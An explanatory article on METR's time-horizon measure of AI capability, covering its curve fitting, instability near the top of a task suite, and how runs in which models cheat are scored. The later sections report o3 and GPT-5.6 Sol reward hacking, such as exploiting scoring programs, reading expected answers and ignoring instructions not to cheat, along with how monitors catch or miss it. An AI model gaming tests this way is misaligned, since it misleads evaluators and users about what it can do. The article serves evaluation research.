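# How third-party evaluators report AI capabilities that exceed the range of their tests

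## Outside evaluators and the time-horizon measure

Third-party evaluators test AI models built by others and publish their findings. They run each model through a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with set scoring rules, and use the results to estimate what the model can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, note that many developers have committed to choosing their safeguards according to such measurements. Every suite has a hardest task, so when a model solves nearly all the tasks, the results establish a minimum for its ability but give little information about the maximum, and the evaluator must decide what to publish.

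Four evaluators come up repeatedly in this field. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities, including skill at cyberattacks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath and combines scores from many tests into one index. ARC Prize, a foundation, maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for most people but were very hard for AI models for years. Some of these groups also use each other's work. METR runs its tests on Inspect, open-source software from the UK institute, and Epoch AI republishes METR's results.

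METR split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023 and has about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express. Donations pay for most of its work. On its About page, METR lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical assistance to the European AI Office. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models.

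Barnes, METR's chief executive, wrote in a fundraising post that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples were this free access and METR's openness to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. The About page now rules out donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which removes the second conflict. METR still depends on that access, and it is hard to see how an outside evaluator of unreleased models could avoid doing so.

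### From timed people to a fitted curve

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. With ordinary tests, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models soon ace each new one, and scores on its harder replacement are not comparable with the old scores. No single test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough for the models of 2025. METR therefore combined three sets of tasks and used the time humans take as a common scale.

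METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on the tasks. They work in the same computer environment as the AI models and earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR records their screens to prevent cheating. The time a skilled person needs for a task is called the human baseline. Where several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For example, if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task length is two hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this average because human times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

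Failed human attempts do not count towards a task's length. Kwa and colleagues argue that many failures had causes irrelevant to a model, such as boredom, a lack of the right expertise, or a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. But the people who finish a hard task are likely to be the faster ones, so dropping the rest makes the task look shorter than it is and the models look weaker. The bias is probably largest on the long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

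Next the model attempts each task several times. It uses a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it through the task within limits on time and the amount of text it may process. METR first tunes this set-up on a separate group of practice tasks. The 2025 paper used about eight attempts per task, while METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives six. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before the results go into the analysis.

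METR then fits a curve to the results, separately for each model:

p(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p(success) is the predicted probability that the model completes a given task, and t is the task's length in human time. The two unknowns are the 50% time horizon, h, and the slope, β, which sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural logarithms, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the model's predicted chance of completing the task is 50%.

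The formula is easier to read as the predicted odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which are (h/t)^β. If the slope β is 1, a model has 2 to 1 odds of succeeding at a task half as long as its horizon, or a 67% chance.

To find h and β, METR looks for the pair of values that makes the observed results most probable. In the notation of a METR note of March 2026 on the method's assumptions, the quantity to maximise is

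Σ w (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p))

where the sum runs over all tasks, S is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded, p is the success rate that the curve predicts for it, and w is the task's weight. The weights deal with near-duplicates. METR groups similar tasks into families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. Sixteen tasks in one family then count as much as four unrelated ones.

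The method borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and psychological tests, which estimates a question's difficulty from test-takers' answers. METR instead sets difficulty in advance from the time humans take, so it can express the result in hours. Any error in the human times therefore directly affects the horizon.

The same curve yields a horizon for any success rate. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so (h/t)^β must equal 4. Solving for t gives the 80% time horizon:

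80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

In its March note, METR puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.6 (12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 71 minutes). The same curve gives the model an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 66% on a four-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task. With a slope of 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be three hours.

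A tenfold gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons is wide compared with the models Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The 50% horizon is usually quoted, but the 80% horizon is more relevant to anyone who needs a dependable model. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could swing the result.

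### The tasks in Time Horizon 1.1

METR introduced the Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1) task suite in January 2026 and used it for its published horizons until the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). TH1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families, from three sources.

| Source | Tasks | Human time per task | Subject and examples |
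|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of office and software work: pick the file most likely to hold a password, complete a word of code |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 157 | About a minute up to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning: look up a fact, fix a fault in a molecular simulation, speed up a trading program |
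| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research: repair a damaged language model, predict the best way to spend a training budget |

The tasks are unevenly spread in length. All the SWAA tasks take half a minute or less, 31 tasks take eight hours or more, and the other 131 fall in between. Kwa and colleagues point out a gap in the first suite between the SWAA tasks, which mostly take 2 to 15 seconds, and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at around four minutes. Horizons in this gap are hard to measure. Leading models now have horizons above the gap, but these are hard to measure too because there are few long tasks.

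METR keeps most of the tasks private to reduce the chance that models train on them. About 15% are public: one SWAA task, 28 from HCAST and all five from RE-Bench.

Human baselines are also scarcest for the longest tasks. In the first suite, 148 of 169 tasks had them. Most tasks in TH1.1 also have them, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A researcher estimates the other 26 lengths, sometimes with an expert's help, by comparing similar tasks or using the time someone took on the task while checking that it worked. Long tasks have few baselines because paying several specialists for days of work on one task is expensive, and many of the specialists fail.

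The task lengths are themselves uncertain. The March note compares repeated timings of the same tasks and concludes that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of the true length. For researchers' estimates, the factor is four, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take three hours or twenty. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but not by much with only three or four successes per task, which is about what the first suite had outside SWAA.

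Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR rests its results on "an exceedingly small, biased sample of their peers". The objection has some basis, since METR's own employees timed the SWAA tasks and most of the hired professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A different group would have taken different amounts of time. But if that group were slower on every task by the same factor, every model's horizon would rise by that factor, and the models would compare as before. The objection therefore mostly weakens the absolute claim that a given model has a horizon of a certain number of hours. It would affect the trend only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible given how METR set the times for the long ones.

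### How METR calculates the confidence interval

A horizon such as 320 minutes is a point estimate, meaning a single best guess. METR publishes it with a 95% confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

METR estimates the interval with a bootstrap. Its suite is one sample of the tasks it might have used, and the bootstrap simulates other samples by drawing repeatedly from that one. The suite has about 80 task families, so the computer draws 80 at random with replacement, which means some appear more than once and others not at all. Within each chosen family it draws tasks in the same way, and for each task it draws from the recorded attempts. It then recalculates the weights, fits the curve to the resampled data and records the horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the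 interval from the spread of the resulting horizons.

Drawing whole families first matters because a model that solves one crossword task will probably solve the next. Treating the two as independent evidence would make the interval too narrow.

The intervals are still wide. In January 2026 METR put GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, at 214 minutes with an interval from 117 to 480, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, at 320 minutes with an interval from 170 to 729. (A correction in March lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.) The two models can be compared more reliably than these overlapping intervals suggest, because both attempted the same tasks. If the suite happens to contain tasks that are unusually easy for their length, both horizons rise together. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the trend across models more than any one model's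 value.

The interval reflects random variation in the choice of tasks and in the attempts. It does not account for errors in the human times or for the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported interval, and the bootstrap cannot estimate by how much.

### What a horizon of so many hours means

The most common mistake is to take the time horizon for the length of time that a model can work alone. The Indian Express's article on METR's chart makes this mistake when it describes the question of interest as how long AI agents "could work before getting stuck". The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. The model's own working time does not enter the calculation, so running a model for a week does not give it a one-week horizon. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times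 faster than people, according to METR, partly because they write code in one go and have less to look up. A model with a 12-hour horizon might need only two hours for a task that takes a person 12.

METR uses "long task" to mean a connected piece of work, such as tracking down faults in a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work between them.

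A looser reading treats the horizon as the length of the longest task a model can complete. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it in nearly those words, although the figures it republishes come from METR's fitted curve. However, models can complete some tasks longer than their horizon. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in the first paper but succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Models also fail some tasks far shorter than their horizon.

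The 50% in a time horizon could mean that a model always succeeds at half of the tasks of that length, or that it succeeds half of the time at each of them. METR says that the actual pattern is between the two. GPT-5's horizon on the first suite was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

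In METR's measure, "human time" means the time a newcomer takes, because the tasks are self-contained and the people timed have never seen the material before. To test how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave real faults from one of METR's own software projects to both hired professionals and the project's maintainers. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and an outsider 81. The AI models' success fitted the outsiders' times better, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by someone who knows the job. The comparison covered only a handful of faults, so the exact ratio is only a rough estimate.

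The tasks are also tidier than most work. A program scores them automatically, no other people or AI agents take part, and a single mistake rarely causes failure. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 features of messiness. They found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, including those outside software.

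### Where the scale stops

To measure a model's capabilities, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes this as bracketing the model's capabilities from both sides. As models improve, they rarely fail even the hardest tasks. A test is saturated when models complete nearly all of its tasks. The measurement ceiling is the capability level above which the test can no longer reliably tell models apart. A model can exceed this ceiling while still failing a few tasks.

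If a bathroom scale only goes up to 150 kilograms and the needle rests against the stop, the person weighs at least 150 kilograms. This is a lower bound because it gives a minimum without showing how far above it the true weight is. Two people who both push the needle to the stop may differ by one kilogram or by fifty. Statisticians call such a reading censored, meaning that the true value lies somewhere beyond a known limit.

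The upper limit of METR's time-horizon measure is hard to spot because the fitted curve can still produce an estimate in hours for a model whose results hardly constrain it, and that estimate looks like any other. METR has had to mark the limit by judgement. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) called the TH1.1 suite "nearly saturated", and on 8 May 2026 it added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

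## Why an estimate becomes unstable near the top of a test

METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, but its measure becomes unreliable above 16 hours because a model near that limit fails too few of the long tasks. With so few failures, there is little evidence against a much longer horizon, even though the model's successes are evidence against a much shorter one.

If the fitted curve crosses 50% beyond the longest task, the estimate depends on the assumption that success falls beyond the tested range in the same way as within it.

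### A worked example with two models

Suppose a test has ten tasks at each of five lengths (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours) and each model attempts every task once. The evaluator fits METR's logistic curve and weights every task equally. The table shows invented results for two models, with small changes to how many 16-hour tasks each one solves.

| Model | Solved at 1 h | 2 h | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h | 50% time horizon |
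|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5.6 hours |
| A, one fewer | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5.1 hours |
| A, one more | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 6.4 hours |
| B | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 45 hours |
| B, two fewer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 hours |
| B, one fewer | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 28 hours |
| B, one more | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 132 hours |
| B, two more | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 | over 17,000 hours |

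Model A solves six of the ten 4-hour tasks and four of the ten 8-hour tasks, so its curve must cross 50% between those lengths. One more success on a 16-hour task raises its horizon by about 13%.

Model B solves at least 80% of the tasks at every length, so its 45-hour horizon comes from extending the fitted curve down to 50%, at almost three times the length of the longest task. One more success at 16 hours nearly triples the horizon, because it flattens the curve (the slope β falls from about 1.2 to 0.9) and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a much longer task length. With two more successes, the horizon is over eight years of full-time work, even though the model still fails two tasks.

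The same effect can make a worse result look better. If Model B also fails one of the 1-hour tasks, its horizon rises from 45 hours to about 380. The original curve gave the model a 99% chance of passing each 1-hour task, and the fit scores a curve by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual results. A failure with a predicted chance of 1% therefore counts heavily against the curve (log 0.01 is −4.6, compared with −0.7 for a coin toss). The best fit is now a flatter curve, which makes the 1-hour failure more likely but crosses 50% much later. For Model A, the same extra failure lowers the horizon slightly, to 5.3 hours, because its results on the longer tasks constrain the curve.

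If a model solves every task, no finite estimate of its horizon exists. Fitting selects the horizon that makes the results most probable, and when every result is a success, a longer horizon always makes them more probable. Software may still print a number, but that number depends on where the search stopped or on a limit built into the program. The horizon is also undefined for a model that solves nine out of ten tasks at every length, because the best-fitting curve is a flat line at 90% and never reaches 50%.

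The 80% horizon stays usable for longer because it lies closer to the tasks the model attempted. Model B's 80% horizon is about 15 hours, just within the range of the test. One more success on a 16-hour task raises it to 27 hours, so it is also unstable, but it moves much less than the 50% horizon.

### The long tasks in TH1.1

TH1.1 has far more tasks than this example, but few of them are long. Of its 228 tasks, 26 take between 8 and 16 hours. Only five take 16 hours or more, according to METR's notice on Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage".

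How long the tasks need to be depends on the slope of the curve. Under the formula, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Claude Opus 4.6, would have a 41% chance of success on a 30-hour task, the longest in the suite. METR would need tasks of about 160 hours to see the success rate fall to 20%. With a slope of 1, 64 hours would be enough.

Running the model several times on each task adds less information than running it on more tasks. Six attempts at each of the five longest tasks, those of 16 hours or more, give 30 results, but the evidence is closer to five independent observations than to 30. In METR's data on 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a model's repeated attempts at the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if each attempt succeeded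 independently with the fitted probability for tasks of that length. This suggests that a model mostly either can or can't do a particular task, so running it again mainly confirms the first result.

This problem is older than TH1.1. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, points out that the earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models of the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. METR has since added longer tasks, but the models have also improved, and the suite again has few tasks at the lengths that matter most.

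The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had to estimate most of them. An error in these lengths matters more for a model near the ceiling. In the invented example, if the ten 16-hour tasks really take 12 hours, Model A's horizon falls from 5.6 hours to 5.3, while Model B's falls from 45 hours to about 30.

These errors probably don't cancel out. A task can rank among the longest in the suite because it is long or because someone overestimated its length, so the longest group will contain more overestimates than underestimates. METR's March note concludes that most of the longest tasks are likely shorter than listed, which would make the horizons of the strongest models too high. It describes the size of the effect as very uncertain.

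### Why the interval stretches upward

When a test has enough tasks on both sides of the horizon, the confidence interval extends about as far above the estimate as below it, measured as a ratio. Another METR note, from January 2026, on the limitations of the time horizon, says that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for models near the top of the suite. METR's January figures for TH1.1, from before the March correction, show the upper side beginning to stretch:

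| Model | Estimate (minutes) | 95% interval (minutes) | Estimate ÷ lower limit | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is 2.4 times the lower limit, which is not much worse than for GPT-4, but the upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate.

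Model B shows where this asymmetry comes from. Its best-fitting curve predicts a 78% success rate at 16 hours, and the model solved eight of the ten tasks. The best curve with a horizon half as long, about 22 hours, predicts 65%, which fits noticeably worse. The best curve with a horizon twice as long, about 90 hours, predicts 83%. Ten tasks can hardly distinguish 83% from 78%, so the results are some evidence against the shorter horizon and almost none against the longer one.

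A standard way to turn this into an interval is to try every possible horizon, find the slope that fits best with it, and keep the horizon if the logarithm of the likelihood (the probability of the observed results under that curve) is within 1.92 of the best value. This gives a 95% interval when there is enough data. For Model A, the interval runs from about 3.4 to 11 hours. For Model B, it starts at about 16 hours and has no upper limit. A flat line at 92%, which never crosses 50%, is only 1.89 below the best value for Model B, so the model's four failures are too few to show, at the usual standard of evidence, that it does worse on longer tasks.

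METR's bootstrap gives a similar result, because it draws 80 task families with replacement from the suite's 80, so each draw leaves some out. Suppose that all of a model's failures on long tasks come from just three families. The chance that a draw includes none of the three is (77/80)^80, or about 4.7%. Those draws contain no failures on long tasks, so the fitted horizon can be extremely long. Only 2.5% of draws exceed the upper limit of a 95% interval, so the draws without these failures can determine that limit. If the failures come from four families, the chance falls to about 1.7%, which is below the 2.5% threshold.

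The lower limit is stable because a strong model succeeds on tasks from dozens of families, and leaving out a few families changes it little. So an evaluator may be able to say that a model's horizon is at least a certain length even when it can't say how much longer it might be.

### What the interval leaves out

Every bootstrap draw uses different data but fits the same kind of curve. If success stops following that curve beyond the longest tasks, every draw has the same error, and the spread between draws does not reflect it. Adding more tasks of the lengths already in the suite would narrow the interval, but possibly around the wrong value.

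METR's curve uses a single slope to describe both how reliable a model is on short tasks and how quickly its reliability falls on long ones. As a result, better results on tasks the model usually fails can lower its 80% horizon, as METR's January note on limitations explains. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but has too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. It also has no tasks longer than 30 hours to guide a flexible curve beyond that point. In its March note, METR tries several other curves within the tested range.

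There is some evidence that the relationship between task length and difficulty changes even within the range METR has tested. Nguyen and Fithian compared their estimates of how hard each task is for AI models with how long the task takes people. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time for most lengths, as METR's curve assumes, but it hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

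Nguyen and Fithian could find the flat stretch because METR has many tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason to assume that tasks longer than the current ones follow a straight line either, and the current tasks cannot show whether they do. If difficulty levels off after 30 hours, a model that solves most 30-hour tasks might also solve most 200-hour tasks. If longer projects require something that current models lack, the same model's success rate could drop sharply soon after 30 hours.

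In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with uncertainty in the human times included, and the intervals became 14% wider. The change is modest because random errors in many tasks partly cancel. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

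### Signs that a result is out of range

The raw success rates are the first thing to check. If a model still solves more than half of the longest tasks, its horizon probably lies beyond the tested range, whatever number the fit produces. A few failures are not enough to show that the horizon is within range, especially if they come from only three or four task families. The reason for the low number of failures is also worth checking, since the tasks may be easier than their listed lengths suggest, or the model may have cheated on some of them.

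Another sign of instability is an upper limit longer than the longest task. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. GPT-5's upper limit of eight hours was well within that range, but the upper limits for Claude Opus 4.6 (66 hours) and Claude Mythos Preview (55 hours) were outside it. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, which is within the range, so a reader who saw only that number would have had no warning.

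Evaluators can also test how much an estimate depends on individual tasks by removing each long task in turn, or changing its result, and fitting the curve again. In the worked example, changing the result of one 16-hour task moves Model A's horizon to between 5.1 and 6.4 hours, but Model B's to between 28 and 132 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had become this sensitive to individual tasks. It was about 14.5 hours before the March correction, and Becker said that adding or removing a single task could have made it about 8 hours or 20.

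## Scoring runs in which the model cheats

METR marks each run (one attempt at one task) as a success or a failure before it fits a curve. It usually relies on the task's scoring program, but a model sometimes gets a passing score without doing the work, for instance by getting hold of the expected answer. How METR scores these runs can greatly change the result. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it calculated a 50% time horizon of about 11 hours under its usual rule and more than 270 hours under another.

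METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. Researchers also call this reward hacking. The name comes from training, in which developers reward a model for high scores. METR thinks models learn to cheat during training.

### How METR finds these runs

METR runs each model six times on each of 228 tasks, so it has more than a thousand runs to check per model. According to METR's results page, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several human reviewers then read the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. METR also checks whether the model was allowed enough text, because a model that reaches its limit may fail a task it could otherwise have done.

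METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR looked for cheating by OpenAI's o3. On the RE-Bench research tasks, staff checked for implausibly high scores. When they found cheating, they read every run on the same kind of task and found many more cases, many of them failed attempts that had not produced a high score. Searching for high scores does not work on HCAST tasks, whose scores cannot exceed 1, so METR had a second language model read the runs and report suspected cheating. Both methods flagged many honest runs, so people had to review the results.

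METR compared the language-model monitor with the check for high scores on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to see how much each method missed. Together they found five cheating runs. Both methods caught two, the language model alone caught another two, and the score check alone caught one. If the methods worked independently, the estimated total would be about six (4 × 3 ÷ 2), including one run that neither caught. But cheating that one method catches is probably easier for the other to catch too, so the true number of missed cases could be higher, and five runs are too few for a reliable estimate. METR concluded that its counts might be far too low. It also called the language-model monitor crude and thought a much more accurate one was feasible.

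A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, can also reveal cheating. In a 2025 pilot, OpenAI ran a classifier written by METR over 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3 and returned the reasoning that the classifier rated most suspicious. METR's staff confirmed that these passages contained plans to cheat. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR direct access to the raw chain of thought.

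Some runs are hard to classify even after a close reading. On one set of coding problems, o3 often assumed it had access to the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as cheating, although there were no answers to find. On another task, models used operations that the instructions prohibited. METR could not tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the rule, so it left that task out of its count.

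When a model performs near the top of a test's range, a single mistake in this review can greatly change the result. In the invented example from the previous section, missing one cheating run on a 16-hour task would raise Model B's horizon from 28 hours to 45.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. It had detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested with ReAct, its basic scaffold. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but this time it also published results under two other scoring rules.

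| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (standard rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it relied on other evidence to judge the risk.

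In the invented example, suppose Model B cheated in two of its eight successful runs on 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is 45 hours if those runs count as successes, 21 hours if they count as failures and about 34 hours if the evaluator drops them. The way the evaluator counts two runs out of 50 is therefore enough to double the result. The choice of rule would make little difference for Model A, which is well within the range of the test.

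METR's bootstrap treats the score of each run as fixed, so the interval in the first row of the table does not reflect uncertainty about whether a cheating run should count as a failure. Scoring the same runs under a different rule gives an estimate of 71 hours, well above the interval's upper limit of 40 hours. If METR had published only the first row, it would look unremarkable, because Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar estimate and an even wider interval.

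### Counting cheating as failure

The main argument for METR's standard rule is that the model did not do the task. A person who asked for a working program and got one that only passes the tests would not call the job finished. The rule also lets METR treat every model the same way, which it needs to do to compare them over time. The rule suits the human baselines too, since METR knows of only one case in which a person it was timing cheated as the models do, though people occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

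There is also some evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol breaks rules outside METR's tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites OpenAI's safety documentation for the model. In about one in 400 real coding tasks from OpenAI employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. This rate is low and covers more than cheating on tests, but it suggests that METR's tasks are not the only cause of the behaviour.

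However, a failed run normally shows that a model tried to do a task and could not. A run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether it could have done the work. Some of these tasks may have been well within its abilities, and scoring those runs as failures makes the model look weaker than it is. Two equally capable models would get different horizons if one of them cheated more often. For an evaluator worried about dangerous capabilities, underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it.

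The size of the error depends on why models cheat. If they cheat mainly when they are stuck, most of the cheating runs would have failed anyway, and counting them as failures is nearly right. If they cheat whenever they notice an opportunity, this rule could greatly understate their ability. Evidence from o3 doesn't settle the question. METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, or about 30% of runs. METR suggests that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, but also that seeing the whole scoring program on those tasks may have prompted o3 to cheat. The two sets of tasks also used different scaffolds.

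Any cheating run that the reviewers miss still counts as a success, which could make the 11.3-hour result too high even if the rule itself makes it too low.

### Counting cheating as success

Counting these runs as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. Finding a fault in the scoring program of a 16-hour task may also be much easier than doing the work, so a success obtained this way is weak evidence that the model could complete other 16-hour tasks.

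Still, the result is a useful check because it shows roughly what METR would have published if it had trusted the scoring programs and reviewed nothing. It also covers the possibility that the model could have done all of these tasks honestly. Finding an exploit can take skill, particularly in cybersecurity, where many tasks involve breaking into something. METR suggests that models may sometimes see a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. Skill at finding exploits is worth measuring, but METR would need tasks designed for that purpose and data on how long humans take to find the same exploits.

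The 270-hour figure is also too unstable to take literally, because it is nine times the length of the longest task in TH1.1.

### Dropping the runs

Dropping the cheating runs spares the evaluator from deciding whether the model could have done those tasks without cheating, but it can bias the estimated time horizon if the remaining runs are not typical of the model's ability. If the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping these runs removes tasks that it would have failed and makes the horizon too long. If it cheats mainly on tasks it could have done, dropping them removes successes and makes the horizon too short.

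Dropping runs also removes data on long tasks, where METR has the least. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it left METR with no data for several of the informative long tasks. This can happen even if a model cheats in only a small share of its runs overall, because cheating tends to be concentrated in particular tasks, and a model that cheats in all six runs on a task has none left to score. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run METR generated.

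TH1.1 has so few long tasks that losing several leaves little evidence of where the model starts to fail. This is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, almost six years of full-time work. The lower limit of 13 hours is more informative because it is based on tasks the model solved without detected cheating, but it could be too high if the model would have failed most of the dropped runs.

### Publishing all three results

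Publishing all three numbers shows readers that the choice of scoring rule can change the horizon by a factor of more than 20, which they could not learn from the standard result alone.

The two extreme rules give a rough range for what the test might have shown without cheating. If the model had attempted every task honestly, some of the cheating runs would have succeeded and others failed, so the estimate would usually fall between 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours. This range is too wide to be of much use in judging the model, and it does not account for sampling error or mistakes in the review. The estimate could also fall outside the range, because an extra failure on a short task can sometimes lengthen the horizon of a model near the ceiling.

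The drawback of reporting three numbers is that readers may give them equal weight. Only the standard result is comparable with METR's figures for other models, and the other two exceed 16 hours, the limit up to which METR trusts the suite. I would not average the three or treat the middle one, 71 hours, as a best guess, since it comes from the data set that is missing the most important tasks.

### An earlier case: GPT-5.4

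The scoring rule may already have affected the reported time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which METR added to its results page on 10 April 2026. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* puts the horizon at about 5.7 hours if cheating counts as failure and about 13 hours if it counts as success. This is weak evidence because the article is AI-generated, attributes the figures to an unnamed observer, and wrongly describes the time horizon as the length of time a model can work alone.

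If the figures are right, the rule for scoring cheating determined which of two leading models looked stronger. Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, would be far ahead of GPT-5.4 under the standard rule but slightly behind it if cheating counted as success. The two results for GPT-5.4 differ by a factor of 2.3, and both are below 16 hours, whereas those for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24. More frequent cheating and unstable estimates near the top of the suite could each explain part of Sol's larger gap.

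### Prompts and task wording

METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of the task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Under the standard rule, a change of wording could therefore change a model's horizon even if its capabilities stayed the same. Two evaluators could also find different rates of cheating in the same model.

In 2025, METR tested whether instructions in the prompt would stop o3 from cheating on one RE-Bench task on which it often cheated. METR added one of four instructions to the prompt, ran the model 20 times with each, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Asking the model not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

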